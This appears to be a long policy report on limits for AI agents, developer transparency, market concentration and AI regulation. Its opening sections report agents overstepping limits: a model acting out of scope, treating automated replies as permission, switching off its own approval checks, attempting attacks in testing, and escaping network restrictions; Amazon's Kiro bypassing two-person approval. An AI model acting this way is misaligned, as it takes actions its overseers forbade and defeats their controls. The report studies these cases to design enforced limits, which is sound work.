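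Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. The model also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. An instruction to ask first does little unless somebody can say no and the agent has to wait for the answer.

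The two models rank the other way round in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 warnings for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about one per 1,600 tasks and one per 740, respectively.

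Both results can be right, because AISI gave the models a hacking assignment and removed a safeguard, while OpenAI looked at everyday programming, where few tasks offer much reason to overstep. A model that behaves better in routine work may still behave worse when an attack would help it finish the job. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran 12 models through four safety tests. The tests' safety rankings showed no sign of agreement (Kendall's *W* was 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). A buyer who wants to know whether an agent will keep to its limits therefore needs results from work like the buyer's own.

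### When to state a limit and when to enforce it

In 600 runs of the Tencent experiment, the environment offered no unauthorised action, which is what an enforced limit aims to achieve. No agent overstepped in these runs, whether or not it knew the rule. This result is true almost by definition, but it illustrates the advantage of enforcement, which still works when the agent has lost or misread the instruction.

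A stated limit is enough when a violation would do little damage, somebody would soon notice it, and the operator could undo it. It is also the only practical choice for matters of judgement, such as whether an invoice looks odd enough to ask about. In both cases, the scaffolding should keep the instruction in the agent's memory, and the instruction should name the forbidden actions the agent is most likely to try.

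An agent needs an enforced limit when crossing it once could cause permanent loss or harm people who never agreed to the risk. It also needs one when it reads text from strangers, who may have planted instructions in it, or when it is likely to get stuck and look for another way to proceed. Paying a new bank account, deleting backups and connecting to outside networks should all have enforced limits. AISI reached this conclusion about its own tests and, according to SecurityBrief UK, is redesigning them so that containment does not depend on the model's choices, and adding monitoring that can stop an action as it happens.

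Enforced limits can also fail. Amazon requires two people to approve changes to certain live systems. In December 2025, its coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed that rule, and took down a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent had taken the engineer's place in the approval process along with the permissions. An agent needs its own account, with less authority than the person who starts it.

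An agent must also be unable to change the controls. In one case that OpenAI's simulation flagged, GPT-6 Astra switched on every available action for an automated task and switched off the approval required for each one. If the agent can edit that setting, the approval requirement is only a stated limit, which the agent can ignore.

Sometimes a limit fails because the barrier enforcing it is flawed. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run was supposed to have no internet access but reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

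A barrier that stops one model may also fail against a stronger one released a few months later. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the defences of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Real defences may not fail in the same way, but an organisation that tested its barriers against last year's model should test them again.

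### An experiment that would settle more

The existing studies leave three practical questions open. They do not show how much the wording of a limit matters, whether limits hold when the permitted route fails, or whether it helps to explain a limit that software already enforces. Wang and colleagues propose tests that keep the model and the task fixed and vary how people have deployed the agent. Combining that idea with the Tencent method would give six versions of the same limit:

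1. The operator states no limit.
2. The operator states a general rule, such as "use only our own resources".
3. The operator names the forbidden action.
4. The operator names it, and the scaffolding repeats the rule before each consequential step.
5. Software blocks the action and returns only an error message.
6. Software blocks the action, explains the limit and says whom to ask.

Each version would run both with a permitted route that works and with one that fails, making 12 conditions. The jobs should last for hours, with summaries written by ordinary scaffolding, and the models should be the strongest available. Researchers would record attempts to cross a limit separately from successful ones. They would also record how much of the job the agent finished, because otherwise an agent that gives up at every obstacle would look ideal. Comparing the last two versions would show whether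 an agent treats an unexplained error as a fault to work around. If it does, operators should explain even the limits that their software enforces.

The experiment would have to be large. To be 95% confident that agents cross a limit less than once in 1,000 jobs, researchers need about 3,000 runs with no crossings. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra in the network test, that comes to about $504,000 for each condition and $6 million for all 12. A large developer could afford that. In October, OpenAI was spending more than $6 million every two weeks on its review of old tests.

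The main weakness would still be the reliance on simulation. A developer could reduce it by running the comparison on agents that do real work inside the company. It would assign versions of the limit at random and use software to block the forbidden action under every version, so agents could try to cross the limit but not succeed. Few organisations outside the frontier developers run enough agents to do this, so the public would depend on those companies to run the experiment and publish the results.

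## Does concentration make developers less transparent?

There is good evidence that leading developers disclose little about their models. There is much less evidence that this is because there are few of them, but people often treat the two claims as one. United Nations University, summarising figures on how many AI models now come from companies rather than universities, writes that "the price of that dominance is transparency". Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency* describes AI companies as growing more secretive "as their power and profiles blossom".

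Concentration and secrecy can increase together without one causing the other, and the right remedy depends on whether concentration is the cause. If it is, a market with more developers should be more open. Otherwise, a government could break up every large developer without making any of them more transparent.

### How the Transparency Index scores companies

The most detailed measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities have published three times since October 2023. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 concern what went into the company's flagship model, such as data and computing power; 30 the model itself; and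 36 its use after release. A company gets a point for each adequate public answer.

Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A high score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise. It also reflects the company's own disclosures, which outsiders may be unable to check.

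| Company | Main customers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Businesses | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Both | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Both | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Businesses | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | Both | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Both | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | Consumers | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Both | – | – | 26 |
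| Mistral | Both | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Consumers | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | Both | – | – | 14 |

The average score of the companies in each edition was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The latest 17-point fall exaggerates the change, because in 2025 the researchers introduced 55 new questions, kept only nine unchanged, and added four companies that all scored below average. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which still treated the 2025 edition as current in October, advises caution because the questions changed. The nine companies in both editions fell only six points, from 55 to 49, and the 2025 questions were stricter.

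Some developers stopped disclosing information of a kind they had previously published. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. Meta published a list of the harmful behaviours it tried to prevent in its Llama 2 model, but released neither a similar list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

Companies disclose least about what goes into their models. They earned 27% of the available points on that group of questions, compared with 46% on the model itself and 49% on its use. On the properties of the training data, such as its size and mix of languages, the average score was 15%, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a high score reflects a model's ability or the presence of the test questions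 in its training data.

The total score is only a rough guide to whether outsiders can oversee a developer. Disclosing the water used in training earns one point, the same as disclosing major security incidents. A company could therefore score well without disclosing that an agent had broken into someone's server.

### Safety results and models used in-house

Developers publish more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies disclosed tests of capability, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, also finds that almost all leading frontier developers report results on standard tests of capability, but few do so for tests of safety, fairness and similar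 qualities.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, separately graded companies' safety practices in July 2026. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company earned more than a C+, and that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. The grades concern safety more than disclosure, but weaker commitments also give outsiders less to check a company against.

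Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, counts 95 notable models in 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from a university. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together about 44% of the total. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. The research group Epoch AI chose the models by hand, so the count is not a census. Industry's share is also a poor measure of concentration, because it doesn't show how many companies made the 87 models.

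Outsiders know least about the models that developers use in-house. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have used newer models internally before release too. The Transparency Index can reveal little about this practice, because it scores each company on a model the public can already use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that regulators cannot reliably determine for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. Internal systems may also change faster than public ones, because no outside customers need a stable version, so a description of one may be out of date within months.

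Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend disclosing a model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and who governs it. For the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, that might have meant disclosing how well it could exploit security flaws, which tests it was running in, which safeguards OpenAI had relaxed and who could halt it. Some of this would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider how to reduce the risks of disclosure, and intend their framework for both public documents and confidential reports to regulators, such as those California requires.

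### How having few developers could cause secrecy

Customers who can't easily leave have little power to demand information. A developer gains by disclosing something only if keeping it secret would drive away customers whose yearly revenue is worth more than disclosure would cost through copying, lawsuits or weaker security.

Suppose R is $10 billion and K is $300 million. If customers have few alternatives, s might be 1%. Secrecy then costs the developer $100 million, which is less than K, so it doesn't disclose. If customers have many alternatives and s is 5%, secrecy costs $500 million and the developer does better to disclose.

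The index gives some evidence that customers can get information from developers. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses average 68 points, those that sell to both businesses and consumers average 30, and the two consumer companies average 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on another company's model asks more questions than a person using a chatbot because the business takes on some of the model's risks. Their result does not show that businesses get fewer answers when they have fewer suppliers. Customers also have no reason to ask about a model they will never use, so even strong competition for customers might not lead developers to disclose much about internal deployment.

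Evaluators need developers' permission to test a closed model before its release or to study one in internal use. If five companies build all the frontier models, an evaluator who offends one of them could lose access to a fifth of the field, so evaluators have a reason to be tactful. OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic chooses which evaluators may work inside the company.

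The Transparency Index itself relies on companies' cooperation. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, reports in its summary *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year. One company that declined said its team was too busy. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six for which researchers had to search public documents averaged 25. Part of the gap arose because companies revealed new information in their reports, and part probably because secretive companies are less likely to write one.

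But small developers can refuse access too, and neither Mistral nor Midjourney submitted a report. The power to refuse comes from owning a closed model. In a market with 50 such companies, an evaluator would need permission from all 50, though one refusal would matter less.

Large developers also hire many of the people who could scrutinise them. Most new AI PhDs go into industry, and Kevin Klyman, one of the index's main authors, left for Google in October 2025. The team had already finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. A shortage of outside experts makes secrecy more effective, because fewer people know what to ask or can interpret the answer, though it doesn't give a company a reason to keep secrets. Adding developers could make the shortage worse, since they would recruit from the same small group.

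A small number of companies may also find it easier to lobby against disclosure rules. Suppose a rule would cost developers $100 million in total. With five equal developers, each would save $20 million by defeating the rule, enough to pay for many lobbyists. With 100, each would save only $1 million and might leave the lobbying to others. New York's legislators removed mandatory audits from the RAISE Act before it passed. Lobbying could explain the removal, but the removal alone does not show who caused it.

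OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian committee in October that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, although a company can support a requirement in general and still lobby over its definitions. Wan and colleagues also looked at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Those five had similar scores, between 31 and 46, but the researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

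### Other reasons to keep quiet

Competition can encourage secrecy as well as openness. In the example above, more rivals made customers readier to leave, but more rivals would also be able to copy whatever the developer revealed. If the added risk of copying raised K from $300 million to $600 million, the developer would stay quiet in the competitive market too. Concentration could therefore increase or reduce disclosure, depending on whether it has more effect on customers' readiness to leave or on copying.

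When developers explain why they withhold information, they often mention rivals. Anthropic calls the information proprietary on 27 of the index's 100 questions. Google says that revealing how much computation it used for training "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". A company hiding something embarrassing could say the same, so these statements are weak evidence on their own. But they fit the history of the field. In 2020, developers released training code for roughly as many notable models as they withheld it for. Wan and colleagues connect the more recent declines in disclosure to AI's change from a research discipline into a commercial market.

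Changes in market shares also give the concentration theory little support. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that language-model services became much less concentrated between early 2023 and early 2026. If concentration were the main cause of secrecy, disclosure should have improved fairly steadily over that period. Instead, the index's average rose and then lost most of its gain. Three averages based on different companies and questions can't disprove the theory, but they fit better with the idea that competition rewards secrecy.

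Security is a good reason to withhold some details. Google argues that a description of its training data could help somebody plant false or harmful material in it, and that technical figures could help attackers reverse-engineer a model. A developer that has just found a flaw should usually fix it before explaining how to exploit it. But eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, describe how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues think companies can do so at the index's level of detail with little or no loss of security. No company adequately discloses how far a model's training data overlaps with its tests, and it is hard to see how that information would help attackers. Security also cannot justify hiding something from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

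Fear of lawsuits explains other gaps better. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, so a developer that lists its data sources may be giving evidence to people who could sue it. Publishing a model's risks could also help injured customers show that the company knew about them. This may be why training data and risk tests are among the weaker areas of the index. A company that expects its use of data to hold up in court has less to lose by naming its sources. IBM earned every point on the questions about what went into its model, and it advertises its models as a safer choice than ones trained on pirated data.

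### Would a few developers be easier to inspect?

Someone who wants strong oversight might prefer a concentrated industry because it has fewer companies to inspect. METR has placed six people inside Anthropic. Giving five frontier developers the same attention would take 30 people, while covering the 47 developers of language models that the OECD counted in April would take 282. Few people have the necessary skills, so they would probably have to inspect each company less closely or ignore most of them. The Transparency Index team took a year to assess 13 companies, even with an AI agent helping to find documents.

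A regulator can also get to know a few companies well. Bank supervisors do this, which is partly why Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate developers rather than models. But a few companies are easier to inspect only if the inspector has a right to enter and staff who understand what they find. Without that right, one refusal from a large developer could hide much of the frontier. The inspector may also become reluctant to punish a company that hospitals and government departments cannot do without.

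With more developers, inspectors could compare one with another. IBM discloses six items that no other company discloses, which makes it harder for the others to claim that disclosing them is impossible. A regulator with only one developer to inspect would have to rely on that developer's account of what was feasible.

This suggests that inspection works best with a handful of developers, few enough to watch closely but enough to compare. The frontier already has roughly that many. The main obstacle to inspecting them is access, which a law could require without changing the number of companies.

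### Comparing companies of similar size

If size caused secrecy, large companies should disclose less than small ones. The index's six established technology companies average 41.0 points, and its seven start-ups average 40.4. Wan and colleagues give averages of 46.4 and 35.6, but these do not match the final scores of the companies they list. By either calculation, the established companies disclose no less than the start-ups.

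Differences within each group are much larger. IBM scores 95 and Alibaba 26, though both are huge listed companies that publish their models' weights. Among the start-ups, Writer scores 72 and Midjourney 14. The five main American frontier developers range from 46 for Anthropic to 14 for xAI. Companies under similar pressures can evidently make very different decisions about what to disclose.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. The spread between companies partly supports that, but companies also face different incentives. IBM sells to cautious businesses, so its choice makes commercial sense. Meta, whose model reaches people through WhatsApp and Instagram, would gain fewer customers by copying it.

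The comparison has a more serious weakness as evidence that leadership encourages secrecy, because the most open companies had less to hide from competitors. IBM puts the total cost of building one of its Granite models at about $10 million, and Writer puts its own at $7 million to $8 million. The secrets of a frontier model are worth far more. The five frontier developers average 33 points and the other eight companies average 45, but IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. Without those three, the remaining five average 26.

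Every company in a given edition operates in the same concentrated industry, so comparing them can show whether large companies disclose less than small ones, but not whether they would all disclose more if the industry had twice as many developers.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

Researchers would need to measure disclosure before and after concentration changed in one market, and compare it with a similar market where concentration stayed the same. Suppose one of four leading makers of image models buys another, while the makers of speech models all remain independent. Over the next two years, the average disclosure score of the image companies falls from 40 to 30, and that of the speech companies falls from 42 to 36. The estimated effect of the merger is:

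(30 − 40) − (36 − 42) = −4

The image companies lost ten points, but they would probably have lost six of those anyway, because the speech companies lost six without a merger. This reasoning holds only if the two markets would otherwise have moved together, which researchers could check by comparing their scores from earlier years. Researchers would also need to study several mergers, and some markets that new companies entered, because a single merger might coincide with a lawsuit or a change of chief executive.

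The index can't yet support such a study, since only nine of its questions have stayed the same and a company's score depends heavily on whether it writes its own report. Researchers would need to ask the same questions every year and collect the answers in the same way from every company. Supervision of agents depends on disclosures about incidents, outside testing and internal deployment, so researchers should score these separately from matters such as water use. They should also separate voluntary disclosures from those the law requires. New York's and Illinois' reporting duties begin in January, and if several new developers entered the market that year, researchers who mixed the two could credit competition for disclosures the law had required.

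## Do rules restrain the largest developers or entrench them?

From January, New York's and Illinois' laws will require the largest developers to report incidents. Some critics expect such duties to help the companies they target, because a rule that a large company can easily afford to follow may keep smaller rivals out. Others worry more that officials with the power to enforce strict limits by stopping dangerous systems could also use it to stop a political opponent's system. Either way, making operating limits firmer could leave fewer people or organizations in control of AI.

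### How a rule could protect the companies it targets

A regulator that ends up serving the industry it oversees is an example of what economists call regulatory capture. In frontier AI, the argument has four steps:

1. Much of the cost of obeying a law is fixed, because a small company needs a safety framework, lawyers and an auditor just as a large one does.
2. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, so some small companies close and others never start.
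3. The remaining companies earn more, and officials come to depend on them for expertise.
4. Those companies use their money and expertise to shape the next law, which is even harder for a newcomer to obey.

Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman of the FTC, warned in September that companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

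The last step can also lead to weaker rules. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's research, warns that dominant companies could steer both regulation and deregulation to their own benefit. For example, a developer could persuade legislators to drop an audit requirement or to impose one on a rival.

### The same $5 million for three companies

Legislators can weaken the second step by exempting small companies. Suppose a law costs every company it covers $5 million a year. The last column of the table shows what happens if the law covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the main duties in California's SB 53 do.

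| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue, no threshold | Share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 0%, but 1% as soon as revenue passes the threshold |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The threshold lets the smallest company pay nothing, where it would otherwise pay a share 2,500 times as large as the biggest company's, but it moves the problem to companies that are about to cross it. At a profit margin of 10%, a company that passes $500 million needs another $50 million in revenue to earn back the $5 million. A company near the threshold might put off growing, though it couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting in two, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates. The European threshold depends on computing power, so it could cover a newcomer that has trained a large model but earned almost nothing.

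For a company at the frontier, $5 million is trivial next to the cost of training. In the earlier example, a market worth $240 billion a year has room for 5.3 firms that each spend $45 billion on training. Adding $5 million to each firm's costs leaves that figure at 5.3. A rule would have to cost each firm more than $3 billion a year to push the figure below five.

Disclosure and audit duties are very unlikely to cost that much, but a licensing requirement could. If a developer would earn $40 million a day from a new model, a 90-day wait for official approval would cost it $3.6 billion. The entrenchment argument is therefore much stronger against licensing than against disclosure and audits, especially if an official can approve one company's model while a rival's is still waiting.

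### What happened under Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on the second step comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps then fell by half. These figures count every app equally, regardless of how many users it has.

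*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examines the outside suppliers that websites use for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, which raised concentration by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

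These results fit the entrenchment argument, but they show the effects a broad law can have without a high threshold. The GDPR applies to almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data and excuses small ones from only a few duties, whereas the American frontier laws cover a handful of very large companies.

The study of suppliers also points to a disadvantage that small firms would face wherever the threshold was set. The websites chose which suppliers to keep, and they may have trusted well-known ones to obey the law. A hospital might likewise prefer a developer with an Illinois audit to a start-up that the law exempts. The start-up could pay for an audit voluntarily, but the exemption was supposed to spare it that expense.

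There is less evidence on AI laws. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality controls that the AI Act requires for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and about €71,400 a year to maintain them. The yearly cost would be 3.6% of revenue for a start-up earning €2 million. But these estimates were made before the law passed, and they do not cover its duties on frontier models. No developer appears to have published what it spends to comply with SB 53.

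Industry representatives also blame differences between state laws. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, the technology lobbyist, expects inconsistent rules to hurt small businesses most and to drive some services out of some states. One of his examples was online safety law, which requires companies to check users' ages but forbids them to keep the information needed to do so. That is a real difficulty for a small website, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions and all three states exempt small companies from the main duties.

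### Which bills the companies supported

The leading developers have not consistently supported safety laws, which suggests that such laws do not reliably protect them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and Anthropic only cautiously supported an amended version. Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 the following year, and by October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both welcoming mandatory incident reporting.

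The companies may have become more willing to accept rules because they took the danger more seriously, because they expected rules anyway, or because they saw that rules could hurt competitors. Their public statements don't show which. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

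According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), Amodei's June proposal would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power. That would exempt the thousands of small companies that build products on other people's models, but a well-funded newcomer would face the tests just as it became a serious competitor. Someone who thinks such models are dangerous will see testing that newcomer as the purpose of the rule.

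### The request for an antitrust exemption

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. That makes it legally risky for developers to slow down together. In September Amodei said the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have also sought more than permission to talk, approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage earlier in the year secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

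Officials and competitors criticized the request for an antitrust waiver. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Ferguson said. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a Canadian competitor of the leading American AI companies, objected to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and did not see the need for a waiver.

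The critics have a strong case when companies are only sharing information. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. So OpenAI could probably warn Google about a trick that agents use to escape a sandbox. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. If the two companies agreed that neither would release a new model before March, customers would lose the benefit of competition between them until then.

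A safety motive might not excuse such an agreement. A society of engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Felstead warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Customers have since sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, claiming that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The claim is unproven, but it gives the companies a reason to be nervous.

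For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted a panel of antitrust experts. Most of them opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from officials would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A letter can cover one narrow agreement, and officials can withdraw it if the companies abuse it, but it does not protect companies from private lawsuits.

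Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the delay itself, because developers would then be obeying the law and would not need to make a deal with their competitors. Congress would also set the length of the delay, which critics of an exemption do not want the companies to decide among themselves.

### Access for chosen partners

A company can lose ground to larger rivals without paying anything to comply with a law. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. That month the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions than the company's public models, to some "trusted" American organisations before anyone else.

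Developers have a good security reason to give only chosen partners access to a model that finds flaws in software, since the model is safer with people who will repair them. But restricting access also gives those partners an advantage over their competitors. Konwinski calls this trend a "permissioned frontier".

The government now grants some of the permissions. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI itself had picked the few businesses that got early access to GPT-4. Whether the government or the developer chooses, a firm that isn't picked gets no access and has little chance to object unless someone publishes the criteria.

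### An order without written reasons

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June essay behind his testing proposal, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. He would limit that power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others) and add safeguards against political favouritism. Two days after Axios reported on the essay, the government stopped two of his company's models without any such safeguards.

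On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

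The government was apparently concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic, the technique consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. The government has not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account against them.

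The Commerce Department lifted the order 18 days later. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for these and future models. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic had also added a safeguard, and the department kept the right to reimpose the order.

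Supporters of a stop power can point out that the order took effect within hours and led to a stronger safeguard. Opponents can point out that officials used it to gain influence over models that did not yet exist, and that no court reviewed their reasons. Both readings are fair. The episode also means that a new law on stop orders could limit the government as well as empower it, if Congress made that law the only way to issue one.

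### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In another dispute in 2026, a government resisted limits that a private developer had set. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains that the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and would not let a supplier dictate its operations.

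MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. Days later, on 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with it. The Defense Department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts reached opposite results.

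| | Federal trial court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A defence procurement law aimed at sabotage | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the department, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Cancelled the designation under this law | The department may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

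In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the company's right to free speech. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that the department's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three disputed actions. The memo assumed that Anthropic could still reach its models after delivering them, a claim the government later abandoned. The government also admitted that no law allowed it to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

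The appeals court had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, but it was applying a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the judges thought the department could reasonably fear a refusal during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use.

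On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

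So far Anthropic has kept its limits and lost the department as a customer. The department has a reasonable argument that elected governments should decide how to defend a country. If only one company made a suitable model, its chief executive could effectively set part of a country's military policy. With several suppliers, the department can buy from one with fewer objections. Anthropic's limits would then keep its own product out of such weapons but wouldn't stop the government from building them. Congress could decide for every supplier which of these uses are lawful.

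The appeals court's reasoning may also discourage developers from building limits into their models. Training a model to refuse some requests is one of the main ways to prevent misuse, but the majority treated such refusals as a reason to exclude a supplier. A developer that wants military contracts therefore has a reason to offer a version that refuses less.

### Seizing power with AI

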